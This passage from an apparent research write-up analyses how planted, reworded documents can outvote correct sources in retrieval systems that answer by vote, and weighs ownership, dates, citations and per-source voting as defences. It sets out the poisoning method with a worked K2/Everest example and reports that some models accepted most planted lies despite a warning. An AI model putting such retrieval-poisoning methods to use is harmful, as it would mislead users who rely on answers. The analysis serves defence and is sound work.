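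### When correlated documents win the vote

As in any plain vote, a false answer wins if its planted votes (p) and the honest votes for the same answer (w) together outnumber the votes for the right answer (r). All three are counted after the system merges any copies it can detect.

Correlation can affect p, w and r. The attacker increases p by writing documents that agree on an answer, reach the top k and look different enough to escape merging. Honest pages increase w when they repeat the same mistake. Merging reduces r when several correct pages are copies of one another, or when the system mistakes separate pages for copies.

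The earlier example had three planted pages, four honest votes for Everest and two for K2. If the planted pages all name K2 in different words, K2 wins by five votes to four. If the two honest votes for K2 come from reprints of one mistaken story and the system merges them into one vote, Everest and K2 tie at four votes each.

### What would show that documents are independent

Differences in wording cannot show that two documents are independent, because an attacker can reword a text at will. The system would need evidence that the authors got their information separately and that no one controls both documents. Metales and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their detectors estimate whether one report derives from another, but cannot establish that the sources gathered their information separately or that the claim is true. Their method does not yet handle separate outlets that agree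 to publish the same lie without copying each other.

Ownership records would have to show that different people control the documents. A shared owner is a good reason to suspect copying, but two domain names or user accounts do not prove two owners, because one person can register both.

Publication dates can rule out some kinds of copying, since a page cannot have copied another that appeared later, but both pages may still have used an older source. Several pages that make a new claim within a few days may be part of a campaign, but breaking news produces the same pattern. The dates would also have to come from a record that the pages' authors cannot alter, such as a web archive.

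A citation chain gives more direct evidence if it leads back to where someone gathered the information. Two pages about the height of Everest have only one source between them if both rely on the same survey. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this standard to medical evidence, counting papers as independent only if they draw on distinct studies, trials or groups of participants. A follow-up paper or a new analysis of the same trial therefore does not count as independent.

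Documents from separate sources can still share the same errors. *GraphEcho* (2026) uses document identifiers to track where evidence came from, but notes that they do not establish statistical independence between studies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that several AI agents may provide little independent information if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. By the same reasoning, two honest authors who write their pages with the same language model may repeat the same mistake.

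The evidence must also come from outside the documents. Anyone who controls a page can add a false author, date or citation to it, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes the same point about any claim of origin that appears only in editable text. Douceur's case for a central authority therefore applies here too. A company wiki already has one in its account system, so it could allow one vote per employee instead of one per page. That would stop an employee from casting ten votes by writing ten pages, but employees could still collude. The open web has no such system for authors, and a search engine's assessment of websites is only a partial substitute.

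A defence should use information about shared sources in the vote itself, because a language model may ignore it. When Metales and colleagues added a note telling models that three identical reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies. Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% and phi4 82%, about as many as without the note. A voting program can enforce one vote per source regardless of how the model responds to the note.

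If the program counts pages as separate only when it has proof that they are independent, a group of planted paraphrases gets one vote, but so does a group of honest pages without that proof. The mountain question would probably still have enough sources for a meaningful vote. An obscure question might have only one honest source left, and one planted page would then be enough for a tie.
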